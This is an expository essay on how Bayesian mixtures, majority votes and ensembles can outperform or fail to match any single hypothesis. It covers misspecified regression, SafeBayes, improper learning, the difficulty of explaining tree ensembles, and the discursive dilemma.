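The prior weight of p is proportional to 1/((p + 2)(ln(p + 2))²), which favours models with few inputs. Equal weights gave indistinguishable results. The coefficients have a normal prior centred on zero with variance σ². The prior for σ² is an inverse gamma distribution, chosen as if a small amount of earlier data had shown the correct overall variance.

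To find the best single hypothesis, let r be a hypothesis's expected squared error. Its expected log loss, in natural logarithms, is

r/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

For any σ², a smaller r is better, and for any r, the best σ² is r. The true coefficients, 0.1 for the first four inputs and zero for the rest, give the smallest r. Their squared error is zero at half the points and averages 1/20 at the other half, so r = 1/40. The best hypothesis therefore has these coefficients and σ² = 1/40. It has the lowest expected log loss and the lowest expected squared error of any hypothesis, and its σ² equals its average squared error.

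### What happened

Grünwald and van Ommen plot the log loss for a single run. After about 90 observations, the Bayesian mixture's loss was more than 30 natural units, or 43 bits, lower than that of the best hypothesis. But its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was far too high, and the mixture was overconfident, predicting a smaller error than it had. Most of its weight was on models with many more than four inputs. It recovered at large sample sizes, but needed much more data to do so with 100 inputs than with 50.

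The wrong assumption about noise caused the problem. When every observation had noise of variance 1/40, with no easy points, the same mixture did very well on all measures. Changing the prior mostly didn't help. A standard prior from the regression literature worked with 50% easy points but failed with somewhat more. Cross-validation and two common model selection criteria, AIC and BIC, also had severe problems.

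Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose the data "evilly". The effect is smaller but persists if the easy points vary slightly. They also cite a master's thesis in which Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in Seattle temperatures and London air pollution. They suspect that with infinitely many inputs the mixture would never recover, but have not proved it. Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

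This is consistent with the earlier result that a Bayesian mixture can't beat the hypothesis that does best in hindsight, because "best hypothesis" here means the one with the lowest expected loss on new data. After 90 observations there are about 45 noisy points and 51 coefficients to fit them with, so some hypotheses pass exactly through every point seen so far. With a small enough σ², they have a far lower loss on those points than the mixture had. But each new noisy point changes which hypotheses fit exactly. After about 100 observations there are as many noisy points as coefficients, and soon no hypothesis fits them all exactly, which may be why the mixture's advantage breaks down around then.

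### How the average gets its shape

If two hypotheses both predict zero at the easy points, one with σ² = 0.001 and the other with σ² = 0.025, the low-noise one gives each easy point five times the density, because the density of a bell curve at its centre is 1/√(2πσ²). Each easy point therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the low-noise hypothesis by five. To keep this advantage, the low-noise hypothesis also has to pass close to the noisy points seen so far, which usually takes many inputs. So the weight moves to hypotheses with many inputs and very little noise.

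At an easy point all the inputs are zero, so each hypothesis predicts its β₀. After a few dozen such points, the hypotheses that still have substantial weight all have β₀ of about zero, so their predictions there are nearly the same. Their predictions differ at a new noisy point, because the data don't yet determine 50 coefficients. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their central predictions, so the mixture is wider at noisy points than at easy ones. This happens to resemble the real noise, although every hypothesis assumes noise of the same width everywhere.

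Grünwald and van Ommen's 2014 version shows this for a variant with one input, where the hypotheses are polynomial curves and the true curve is zero everywhere. After 50 observations, the mixture's variance is far below 1/40 where the input is zero and, on average, slightly below 1/40 elsewhere. The mixture's central prediction is wrong almost everywhere except at zero. Its log loss improves more at the easy points, where the input is zero, than it worsens at the others, and the two kinds of points are equally common.

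Some invented round figures show how this works. Suppose all the hypotheses with appreciable weight have σ² = 0.001 and predict zero at the easy points. At a noisy point, their predictions are spread with variance 0.024 around a centre whose squared distance from the true line is 0.05. If the spread is normal, the mixture has a variance of 0.025 there. (Log loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1.)

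| Forecaster | Log loss, easy point | Log loss, noisy point | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single hypothesis | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of low-noise hypotheses | −2.53 | 1.07 | −0.73 | 0.050 |
| One of them, drawn at random | −2.53 | 59.5 | 28.5 | 0.062 |

The mixture's log loss is 0.3 units per observation lower than the best hypothesis's, or about 30 units lower over 100 observations, even though its squared error is twice as large. This is possible because the formula that links log loss to squared error applies to each hypothesis but not to their average, which has no single σ².

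The last row is for a forecaster who draws one hypothesis according to the weights and predicts with it alone. At a noisy point, that prediction is confident and usually far off, so its log loss is enormous. In the experiment, random drawing also did very badly on log loss until about 100 observations, then became almost as good as the mixture.

### Hypercompression

A predictor that gives the data probability q can encode them in about −log₂ q bits, so a low log loss means good compression. If a hypothesis is true, the code based on it is the shortest possible on average. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the mixture's total log loss on the actual data is lower than that of the best hypothesis.

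If the best hypothesis were true, a large lead for the mixture would be almost impossible. Let p_θ(y) be the density that a hypothesis θ gives to the whole sequence of outcomes, given the inputs, and let p(y) be the mixture's. The mixture is K units ahead when p(y)/p_θ(y) is at least eᴷ. Now suppose that θ is true. The expected value of the ratio is then

∫ p_θ(y) × p(y)/p_θ(y) dy ≤ ∫ p(y) dy = 1.

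By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with an expected value of at most 1 reaches eᴷ with a probability of at most e⁻ᴷ. So

P(the mixture leads θ by at least K) ≤ e⁻ᴷ.

This holds for every θ, so it also holds when the true θ is drawn from the prior, which is how Grünwald and van Ommen state it. A lead of 30 has a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Someone who believed in the hypotheses and the prior should have concluded after 90 observations that something was badly wrong with them, because the mixture's own good performance was evidence against the whole set.

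### Sets that are not closed under averaging

An average of bell curves with different centres is not a bell curve. Log loss depends on these densities, so for log loss the set of regression hypotheses is not convex, meaning that it is not closed under averaging. This is easy to overlook because the average of two lines is a line, so the set is convex if we look only at the coefficients.

If the hypotheses are points on an arc and the truth is a point inside its curve, the averages of two hypotheses lie on the straight segment between them. This segment can pass closer to the truth than any point on the arc, even if both its ends are far away. Distance here stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra expected log loss from forecasting with a given distribution instead of the true one. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when some average is closer to the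 truth than the best hypothesis, and "benign" otherwise. Misspecification is always benign if the set of hypotheses is closed under averaging.

Adding the biases in between was enough for the two biased coins. For linear regression, one would have to add hypotheses whose noise can follow any mixture of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

The geometry also explains why a standard guarantee about the mixture's predictions doesn't ensure that the posterior weights settle near the best hypothesis. Andrew Barron published a theorem in 1998 that bounds the regression mixture's expected regret relative to the best hypothesis by 3 ln n plus a constant after n observations, even though every hypothesis is wrong. If no average could beat the best hypothesis, the mixture could stay within this bound only by being nearly as good as the best hypothesis most of the time. Under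 bad misspecification, it can also do so by averaging hypotheses that are all far from the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen consider independent observations and a prior with enough weight near the best hypothesis in their supplementary material. They conclude that the posterior weights can then fail to settle near that hypothesis only if the mixture does about as well as it, or better, by averaging much worse ones.

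### SafeBayes

One response is to make Bayes' rule slower. Grünwald and van Ommen use exponential weights with log loss, where a learning rate η below 1 gives the data less influence than Bayes' rule does:

new weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the data)^η.

SafeBayes, a method Grünwald proposed in 2012, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and computes the expected log loss on each one when a single hypothesis is drawn at random according to the weights from the earlier observations. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. The experiment used 25 candidates between 1 and 1/256.

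Choosing η by the log loss of the mixture would be more natural, but it would favour values close to 1, where hypercompression is strongest. Hypercompression can't lower the expected loss of the random draw, which is an average of the hypotheses' expected losses and so can't be below that of the best hypothesis. This loss is low only if most of the weight is on good hypotheses.

The slower rule has a neat justification. Let f be the true density and θ* the best hypothesis, and replace each hypothesis θ by

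f(y) × (p_θ(y)/p_θ*(y))^η.

For a small enough η, each of these functions has a total probability of at most one, so they can serve as hypotheses. The one for θ* is the true distribution, f. If we apply the ordinary Bayes' rule to them, the factors f(y) and p_θ*(y) cancel, leaving the weights of the slower rule. Slow updating on the wrong set therefore gives the same weights as ordinary updating on a set that contains the truth. Nobody could build this second set without knowing f, but the weights don't depend on f.

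In most runs, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 after 100 observations, and it soon found the right number of inputs. To reach a given squared error, it needed about twice as many observations as it did without easy points. That is as good as one could expect, because half the data carry almost no information about the line. When the noise really was constant, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than the ordinary mixture.

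SafeBayes chooses an η that depends on the order of the observations even when the order means nothing, and the existing proofs that the method works need restrictive conditions. It also gives up the advantage that comes from averaging, so anyone who cares only about log loss is better off using Bayes' rule unchanged, as Grünwald and van Ommen say.

### Looking for good averages on purpose

Masegosa draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. SafeBayes is designed to concentrate the weights around the best hypothesis, but Masegosa criticizes Bayes' rule for concentrating them this way. He looks instead for the weights that make the average of the hypotheses predict best.

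He uses PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct"). They guarantee, with high probability, that the loss on new data is at most the loss on past data, plus a penalty for moving the weights away from the prior and a term that doesn't depend on the weights. The Bayesian posterior minimizes one of these bounds, but that bound limits the average of the hypotheses' losses, not the loss of their averaged prediction. Vassend had the same problem when he tried to justify his own weighting method, and remarks that the logarithm in these bounds is in the "wrong" place.

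Masegosa subtracts a term that rewards disagreement:

loss of the average ≤ average of the losses − V,

where V is the expected value of the variance of the hypotheses' probabilities for an outcome, divided by twice the square of the largest probability that any hypothesis gives it. For squared loss, the corresponding formula was an exact equation. Here it is only an inequality, and a rather loose one. For equal weights on the two biased coins, it lowers the limit from 1.32 bits to 1.22, and the real loss is 1 bit.

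The PAC^m method of Morningstar and colleagues gets closer by drawing m hypotheses at a time and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. With m = 1 this is the usual average of losses, and as m grows it approaches the loss of the full mixture. For the coins, two draws bring the limit down to 1.16 bits. Half of the time they produce one coin of each kind, and the averaged prediction has a loss of 1 bit. Otherwise they produce the same coin twice, with a loss of 1.32 bits. The change can take a single line of code in an existing program.

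Morningstar and colleagues tested three wrong assumptions on a small neural network with 10,000 training points. The second is the same as in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment. The figures are divergences from the true distribution, so lower is better.

| Wrong assumption | Usual approximation to Bayes | Masegosa's method | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is smaller than it really is | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
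| Noise is constant | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Outcomes have one peak instead of several | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

These are toy problems, designed so that an average can do much better than any single hypothesis. On a more realistic task, predicting the lower half of an image from the upper half, PAC^m also did better than the usual method, but the improvement levelled off or reversed at large m. On one image classification task, Masegosa's variational methods did no better than a single network, which he attributes to a poor prior or too restricted a family of weights.

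Researchers are still working out what is achievable in this situation. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) let the true process come from a larger set than the hypothesis class and derive the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret under log loss.

### What the heaviest hypothesis would tell a listener

The regression mixture predicts an outcome very close to zero when the inputs are zero, and its predictions are much less certain otherwise. No single hypothesis in the set makes both predictions, because each assumes the same amount of noise for all inputs. Removing any one hypothesis has no noticeable effect on the mixture's predictions.

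Showing the listener the hypotheses with the most weight would make matters worse. In the polynomial variant, the model with the most weight after 50 observations had about 50 terms, although the true curve is flat and needs none. A listener would wrongly believe that the curve is complicated and the noise very small. The mixture's lead in log loss comes from the disagreement among many such curves, each of which does badly at the next noisy point, so the lead doesn't support that curve.

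Methods that look for good averages produce weights that are even less suitable as statements of belief. In one of Masegosa's examples, the data are noisier than any of the linear hypotheses allows. His method spreads the weight over lines of very different heights, which together approximate the missing noise. Someone who read these weights as beliefs would think the height of the line was very uncertain, although the data determine it well. SafeBayes instead concentrates the weight near the best hypothesis, which has the right line and could safely be reported, but its forecasts have a higher log loss than those of Masegosa's method.

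Grünwald and van Ommen recommend plotting the mixture's variance against the input as a check on the hypotheses. In their example, the variance dips deeply where the input is zero, which none of the hypotheses could produce. This dip suggests that the noise depends on the input, so the next step is to add hypotheses that allow for this.

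## Votes of classifiers and decision trees

The regression mixture had a low log loss because of the shape of its forecasts. Many predictors instead have to give a plain answer, such as whether a tumour is malignant. A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a class, and a mixture of classifiers makes its best guess by weighted vote. On a yes-or-no question, at least half of the weight agrees with the result, so at least one classifier always gives the same answer as the mixture. The mixture can still follow a rule that none of its classifiers follows, because different classifiers can form the majority on different questions.

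### When the heaviest hypothesis loses

Mitchell, in *Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of a 1997 textbook, imagines three hypotheses with posterior weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The heaviest one classifies a new case as positive, and the other two classify it as negative. A negative answer therefore has a probability of 0.6, although the most probable hypothesis gives a positive one. A Bayes optimal classifier always chooses the answer v with the highest value of

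P(v | data) = Σ P(v | hᵢ) P(hᵢ | data),

which is the mixture's best guess. Mitchell states that no other method with the same hypotheses and prior weights does better on average. As with log loss, this holds only if the prior weights are correct, so it doesn't cover Minka's three circles.

The two lighter hypotheses each contribute half the probability of a negative answer. If we remove either one, the heaviest hypothesis has 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of the remaining weight, and the answer becomes positive. An explanation of the negative answer therefore has to mention both.

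Adding up the votes of many hypotheses can take a lot of computation. The Gibbs algorithm takes less because it draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and uses its answer. In the example, the vote is wrong with probability 0.4 and the random draw with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. When the prior weights are correct, the expected error of the random draw is at most twice that of the vote. This limit doesn't hold under log loss, and in the regression example a random draw did far worse than the mixture.

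### A rule outside the set

Mitchell mentions a "curious property" of the Bayes optimal classifier: its answers to all possible cases need not match those of any one hypothesis. Suppose every hypothesis describes a road as busy during one unbroken part of the day and quiet otherwise, and three such hypotheses have equal weights.

| | 8 a.m. | Noon | 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: busy in the evening only | quiet | quiet | busy |
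| B: busy all day | busy | busy | busy |
| C: busy in the morning only | busy | quiet | quiet |
| Vote | busy | quiet | busy |

If the road has two rush hours, each hypothesis is wrong at a different time, and the vote is right at all three times. No hypothesis in the set gives the same three answers as the vote, because those answers require two separate busy periods. A different pair of hypotheses agrees with the vote each time, as with the three experts who took turns being wrong.

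The vote is also the best choice for minimizing errors when someone is certain that A, B or C is true. Whichever is true, the vote is wrong at exactly one of the three times. A hypothesis picked at random has a one-third chance of being right at all three times and is otherwise wrong at two of them, for an average of 1.33 errors. However, this person must assign zero probability to the vote being right all three times, so picking one hypothesis is better if only a perfect set of answers counts.

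In other sets of hypotheses, some member always agrees with the vote. Suppose that under each hypothesis the road becomes busy at some hour and stays busy until midnight. An equal vote among an odd number of these always matches the hypothesis with the median hour. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) give such threshold rules as an example of this kind of set in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*.

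### Proper and improper learning

A learning algorithm is proper if it always outputs a hypothesis from the set, and improper if it may output something else, such as a vote. Researchers compare the two by how many examples an algorithm needs to reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true hypothesis and however often each kind of case occurs. This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard that gave the PAC-Bayes bounds their name. Unless I say otherwise, the results below assume that some hypothesis in the set is true and that the examples contain no errors.

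With so much in its favour, a proper algorithm with unlimited computing power might seem to have nothing to gain from leaving the set. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, proved otherwise. For every d, they construct a set of hypotheses with 2ᵈ + 1 possible labels for which

- the best algorithm needs at most on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples;
- every proper algorithm needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

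When d is infinite, an improper algorithm can still learn the set, but no proper algorithm can.

We can retell the construction as a story about a secret club. In a population of one million people, half belong to the club. Every member wears a badge that lists all the members, and everyone else wears a blank badge. Each hypothesis is one possible membership list, and the learner has to predict people's badges.

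An improper learner can predict a blank badge for everyone until it meets a member, whose badge reveals the whole list. If each person it meets has more than a 5% chance of being a member, the probability of meeting no members in 90 meetings is below 1%. So 90 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% probability, however large the population is.

A proper learner has to name half a million members. Suppose it meets only non-members. After 90 meetings it can rule out 90 people, but a list chosen from the rest will typically include about half of the remaining non-members, so the learner will predict the wrong badge for about half of the people it meets.

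An equal vote among the remaining hypotheses gives the improper learner's answer. For any person the learner hasn't met, about half of the weight goes to a blank badge, and the other half is split among an enormous number of different lists. The blank badge therefore wins for every such person, even though every hypothesis gives half a million people a written badge. The middle outcome in the three-outcome example won in the same way.

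With only two classes, requiring an algorithm to be proper increases the number of examples it needs by much less. Here d is now the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Any algorithm that outputs a hypothesis fitting all the examples needs at most on the order of (1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples. The best improper algorithms avoid the factor log(1/ε), which is only about 4.6 for an error rate of 1%. Bousquet and colleagues show that for every VC dimension there is a set of hypotheses for which no proper algorithm can avoid this factor.

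The proof extends the road example to many cases. Suppose exactly one of 101 switches is faulty, each hypothesis names a different one, and the learner sees only working switches, drawn at random with repeats. A proper learner can't be sure which switch to name until it has seen all 100 working ones, which takes about 519 examples on average. An improper learner can answer, as the vote does, that every switch works, and it makes no errors from the start.

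*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) proves that the same restriction substantially raises the number of examples needed when one answer has to perform well on several populations at once.

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, found that improper learning has a large advantage for probability forecasts. Each hypothesis in logistic regression is a vector w of d coefficients, with length at most B, and it gives a "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) when the inputs are x. Examples arrive one at a time, and forecasts are scored by log loss. A proper learner must choose its coefficients before it sees the next inputs. Elad Hazan and colleagues proved in 2014 that its regret after n rounds can be on the order of √n when B is at least on the order of log n. Foster and colleagues give an improper algorithm whose regret is at most on the order of d log(Bn). With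 ten inputs, B = 20 and a million rounds, √n is 1,000 and d log(Bn) is about 170, leaving out constants.

The algorithm is a Bayesian mixture over all allowed coefficients, and an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. With a single input and equal weights on coefficients 1 and 10, the mixture gives "yes" a probability of 0.63 at x = 0.1 and 0.87 at x = 1. A single hypothesis would need a coefficient of 5.2 to match the first probability and 1.9 to match the second. The mixture still can't beat the best hypothesis in hindsight, but it stays much closer to that hypothesis than a proper learner can. Foster and colleagues add that the algorithm runs in polynomial time but is not practical.

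### Three voters are enough

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that a majority vote can avoid the factor log(1/ε) for every set of yes-or-no classifiers. For decades, nobody had known whether any algorithm could. His algorithm trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and needs on the order of (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) examples, which matches the known lower limit up to a constant factor.

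Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, reduced the method to its simplest form. The learner splits n examples into three equal blocks, picks any hypothesis that fits the first block perfectly, does the same for the other two, and takes a majority vote. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the vote is at most

10⁷ × (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The constant is so large that the bound gives no useful information about the error with fewer than ten million examples. The theorem describes how quickly the error shrinks but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

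The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three voters are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum, over the three pairs, of the rate at which both voters are wrong. Hanneke, building on work by Hans Simon, sketches why these rates are small. If one voter is wrong about a large group of cases, another voter's training data will probably include many cases from that group. Since the other voter fits its data perfectly, it will be right about most of the group.

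Voting works best when the classifiers learn from separate data. Simon's scheme instead trains one classifier on a third of the examples, another on two thirds and the last on all of them. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) shows that the error of this vote can be larger by a factor of log log(n/d), which is small but avoidable.

A method can sometimes achieve the best rate without a vote. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the support vector machine does so when the hypotheses are straight lines that separate two classes, or planes in higher dimensions. The support vector machine is a proper method that picks the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The proof settles a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974.

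Bousquet and colleagues also measure how well one hypothesis can stand in for a vote. Their projection number is the smallest k of at least 2 such that, for any group of voters, some hypothesis in the set agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent. For lines in a plane k is 4, so one line can always reproduce every result in which fewer than a quarter of the lines dissent. For the road k is 3, but the guarantee doesn't apply because exactly a third of the voters dissent at each of the three times. When k is small, someone who explains a vote by one hypothesis can therefore hope to cover the clear-cut cases, but not the close ones.

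### The cost of computing an explanation

Most explanations of classifiers refer to the inputs instead of the hypotheses. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examine how much computation such explanations require for a single model and for a vote. They study decision trees, among other models. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which gives the answer.

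Suppose a bank uses three decision trees. One asks whether a loan applicant has a high income, one whether the applicant owns a home, and one whether the applicant has a steady job. The bank grants the loan if at least two answers are yes, so an applicant with a high income and a home but no steady job gets the loan. Bassan and colleagues consider five questions about such a decision.

- **Does a given set of inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are?** Income and home together do, so they are a sufficient reason.
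- **How small can a sufficient reason be?** Here it needs two inputs.
- **How few inputs would have to change to reverse the answer?** One is enough, either income or home.
- **If we fix some inputs, what share of the possible values of the others leaves the answer unchanged?** With only the high income fixed, the share is three quarters.
- **How much does each input contribute?** The Shapley value averages an input's effect over all the orders in which someone could learn the inputs. If all combinations are equally likely, income and home each contribute 1/3 and the job contributes −1/6. These add up to 1/2, the difference between this approval and the average approval rate.

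The income tree agrees with the decision, but citing it as the explanation would wrongly suggest that a high income is enough to get a loan.

In a vote this small, anyone can work out the answers by hand. The table shows how hard the questions are in general. "Fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Question | One tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
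|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | fast | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Share of unchanged answers | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

None of the problems with a technical label has a fast solution unless P = NP, which few researchers believe. Those labelled #P involve counting solutions, and researchers believe that both #P and Σ₂ᵖ are harder than NP. A vote of trees is harder to explain than one tree on all five questions. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A vote of linear models is harder to explain than one linear model on the first three questions, and also on the other two if the weights are small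 whole numbers.

All five questions stay hard even when every model in the vote has a fixed size. With linear models, a vote of only two is enough to make the first two questions in the table hard, and a vote of five is enough to make finding the smallest sufficient reason hard.

The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to exactly a target. One linear model can check that the total is at least the target, and another that it is at most the target. If a "yes" requires both votes, finding an input that gets a "yes" solves the problem. Each model is easy to understand on its own, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

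Votes of only a few trees are easier to analyze. Choosing one leaf from each tree determines the vote, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations to examine. Three trees with eight leaves each have at most 512, but a hundred such trees can have about 10⁹⁰. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can be answered quickly. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree, but it is still feasible to find a sufficient reason from which no single input can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

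Voting makes no such difference for neural networks, because a vote of networks can quickly be rewritten as one larger network, which is no easier to explain than the vote.

Bassan and colleagues make clear that these results measure how much computation explanations take, not human understanding. A tree with a million leaves counts as easy to explain if a computer can answer the questions about it quickly, even though nobody could read it. Hardness also refers to the worst case, so a particular forest may be much easier to explain.

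### One tree in place of a forest

A single tree can always reproduce the vote of several trees. To build it, we attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf corresponds to one answer from every tree, so we label it with the result of the vote. The depth of the combined tree is the sum of the original depths. Ten trees of depth 3 give a tree of depth 30 with up to 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion.

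Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed in 1996 to replace a forest with a "born-again" tree that approximates it. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer look for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every possible input. They prove that finding this tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree always matches the forest. They also prove that the sum of the depths of the forest's trees is the best general limit on the single tree's depth. The smallest single tree for the bank's vote has six leaves and reaches this limit, because an applicant may have to answer all three questions before the result is certain.

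In practice the trees are usually much smaller than the limit. Vidal and colleagues trained forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep, on six data sets where forests clearly beat ordinary single trees. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Pruned tree | Accuracy, forest and pruned tree |
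|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 | 95.3%, 94.6% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 | 74.6%, 75.0% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 | 66.0%, 66.0% |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 97.7%, 97.7% |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 | 80.4%, 80.3% |

The pruned tree is the shallowest exact tree without the questions that put all the training examples on the same side. It no longer matches the forest everywhere, but its accuracy is nearly the same. Most of the breast cancer tree therefore reproduces the forest's predictions for combinations of inputs that never occurred in the training data, some of which may be impossible.

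Whether a born-again tree counts as one of the hypotheses depends on which trees the set includes. It isn't one of the ten trees in the forest, and it is usually too deep to be in the set of all trees of depth 3. If the set includes trees of every size, one of them always makes the same predictions as the vote, but that tree has 2,279 leaves, so people could hardly follow it as an explanation.

### The case for one simple model

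In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily comes at the expense of interpretability. She argues that simple models often do about as well as forests or neural networks when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial formula that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, yet three simple rules based on age and the number of past crimes are just as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

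*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper by Rudin and colleagues, offers a reason. Noisy data often allow many different models to perform about equally well. The paper calls these models the Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) specifies that there must be enough noise and that simple models must be able to approximate the complicated ones well. It adds that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise.

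This limit helps reconcile Rudin's argument with the theorems in favour of votes, most of which assume data without errors. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies data that an adversary has partly corrupted. If the learner must output a fixed classifier, choosing the best-fitting hypothesis already achieves the lowest error that anyone can guarantee. Learners that may randomize their predictions can do better, but they can't reach the lowest possible error by drawing only hypotheses from the set. The paper's learners instead draw from majority votes of hypotheses in the set.

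Vidal and colleagues' pruned trees also support Rudin's argument, since they matched the forests on data where ordinary single trees did not. But the researchers had to build the forests first, and a tree with 33 leaves is still a lot to read.

Other evidence goes against her. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicts household income from survey answers. A readable tree explains 28% of the variation in new data, while a combination of 500 trees explains 55%. But a single tree is only one kind of simple model, and others may come closer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting numbers, two of the best are symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines. Explainable boosting machines add up many small trees but can still be readable, because most of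 the trees use only one input each and a reader can view their total as one curve per input.

Even a simple model that is as accurate as a forest doesn't necessarily explain the forest's answers. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* stresses that equally good models can differ greatly in which variables they use and what they predict for a particular person. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. A rule based on race could imitate its predictions fairly well, because race is correlated with both, but it would misrepresent how the model works. She would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations, and would use an equally accurate simple model to make the decisions.

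## Weather maps and puzzle grids assembled point by point

The parts of a weather map or a picture have to fit together, and they may not if each part is a separate best guess. When classifiers vote on unrelated questions, it doesn't matter if different majorities decide different answers.

Suppose the code of a lock is 110, 101 or 011, and a mixture gives these three hypotheses equal weight. Each digit is 1 under two of the three, so it is 1 with probability 2/3, and the digit-by-digit best guess is 111. That code has probability zero under every hypothesis, and therefore under the mixture.

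The error comes from reading off the digits one at a time and ignoring how they depend on each other, not from the mixture's probabilities. The mixture gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three codes with exactly two ones and 0 to every other code. A forecaster who kept only the probability for each digit and treated the digits as independent would give 111 a probability of 8/27 and each possible code only 4/27. Whichever code is right, this forecaster loses 2.75 bits, compared with 1.58 for the mixture.

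Updating after each digit avoids the problem. Setting the first digit to 1 rules out the hypothesis 011. The other two differ in the second digit, so whichever value we choose for it determines the third.

111 has the lowest expected number of errors, as did the vote about the road with two rush hours. But 111 never opens the lock, whereas 110 opens it a third of the time.

### Impossible paths and inconsistent verdicts

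Hidden Markov models infer a sequence of hidden states from noisy signals. For example, they can infer the sounds a speaker is making from a recording. Lawrence Rabiner pointed out in his 1989 tutorial that choosing the most probable state at each moment maximises the expected number of correct states. But the resulting sequence may include a transition that has zero probability under the model.

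Suppose a car is on the north road with probability 0.4 and on the south road with probability 0.6. The north road leads only to a bridge, and the south road leads to a harbour or a tunnel with equal probability. The most probable first position is the south road, and the most probable second position is the bridge, at 0.4, because the harbour and the tunnel have only 0.3 each. But the south road does not lead to the bridge, so this path is impossible. It still gets 1.0 positions right on average, while the most probable complete path, the north road and then the bridge, gets 0.8. Engineers find the most probable complete path with the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the sequence step by step and keeps only the most probable path to each state.

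Groups of people can contradict themselves in the same way. For example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

| | There was a contract | The defendant broke it | The defendant is not liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | no |
| Judge B | yes | no | yes |
| Judge C | no | yes | yes |
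| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the judges' rows are 110, 101 and 011, and the majority's is 111. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers break the law that all three accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2001) prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent collective judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, gives everyone an equal say and applies the same rule to every question.

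The court could vote only on the contract and the breach and deduce that the defendant is liable. It could also vote only on liability, which clears the defendant. A mixture that reports probabilities avoids this choice. With equal weights on the three judges, the contract and the breach each have a probability of 2/3 and liability has a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are consistent, and a contradiction appears only when someone rounds each one to yes or no.

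### Why a blurred map has a low error

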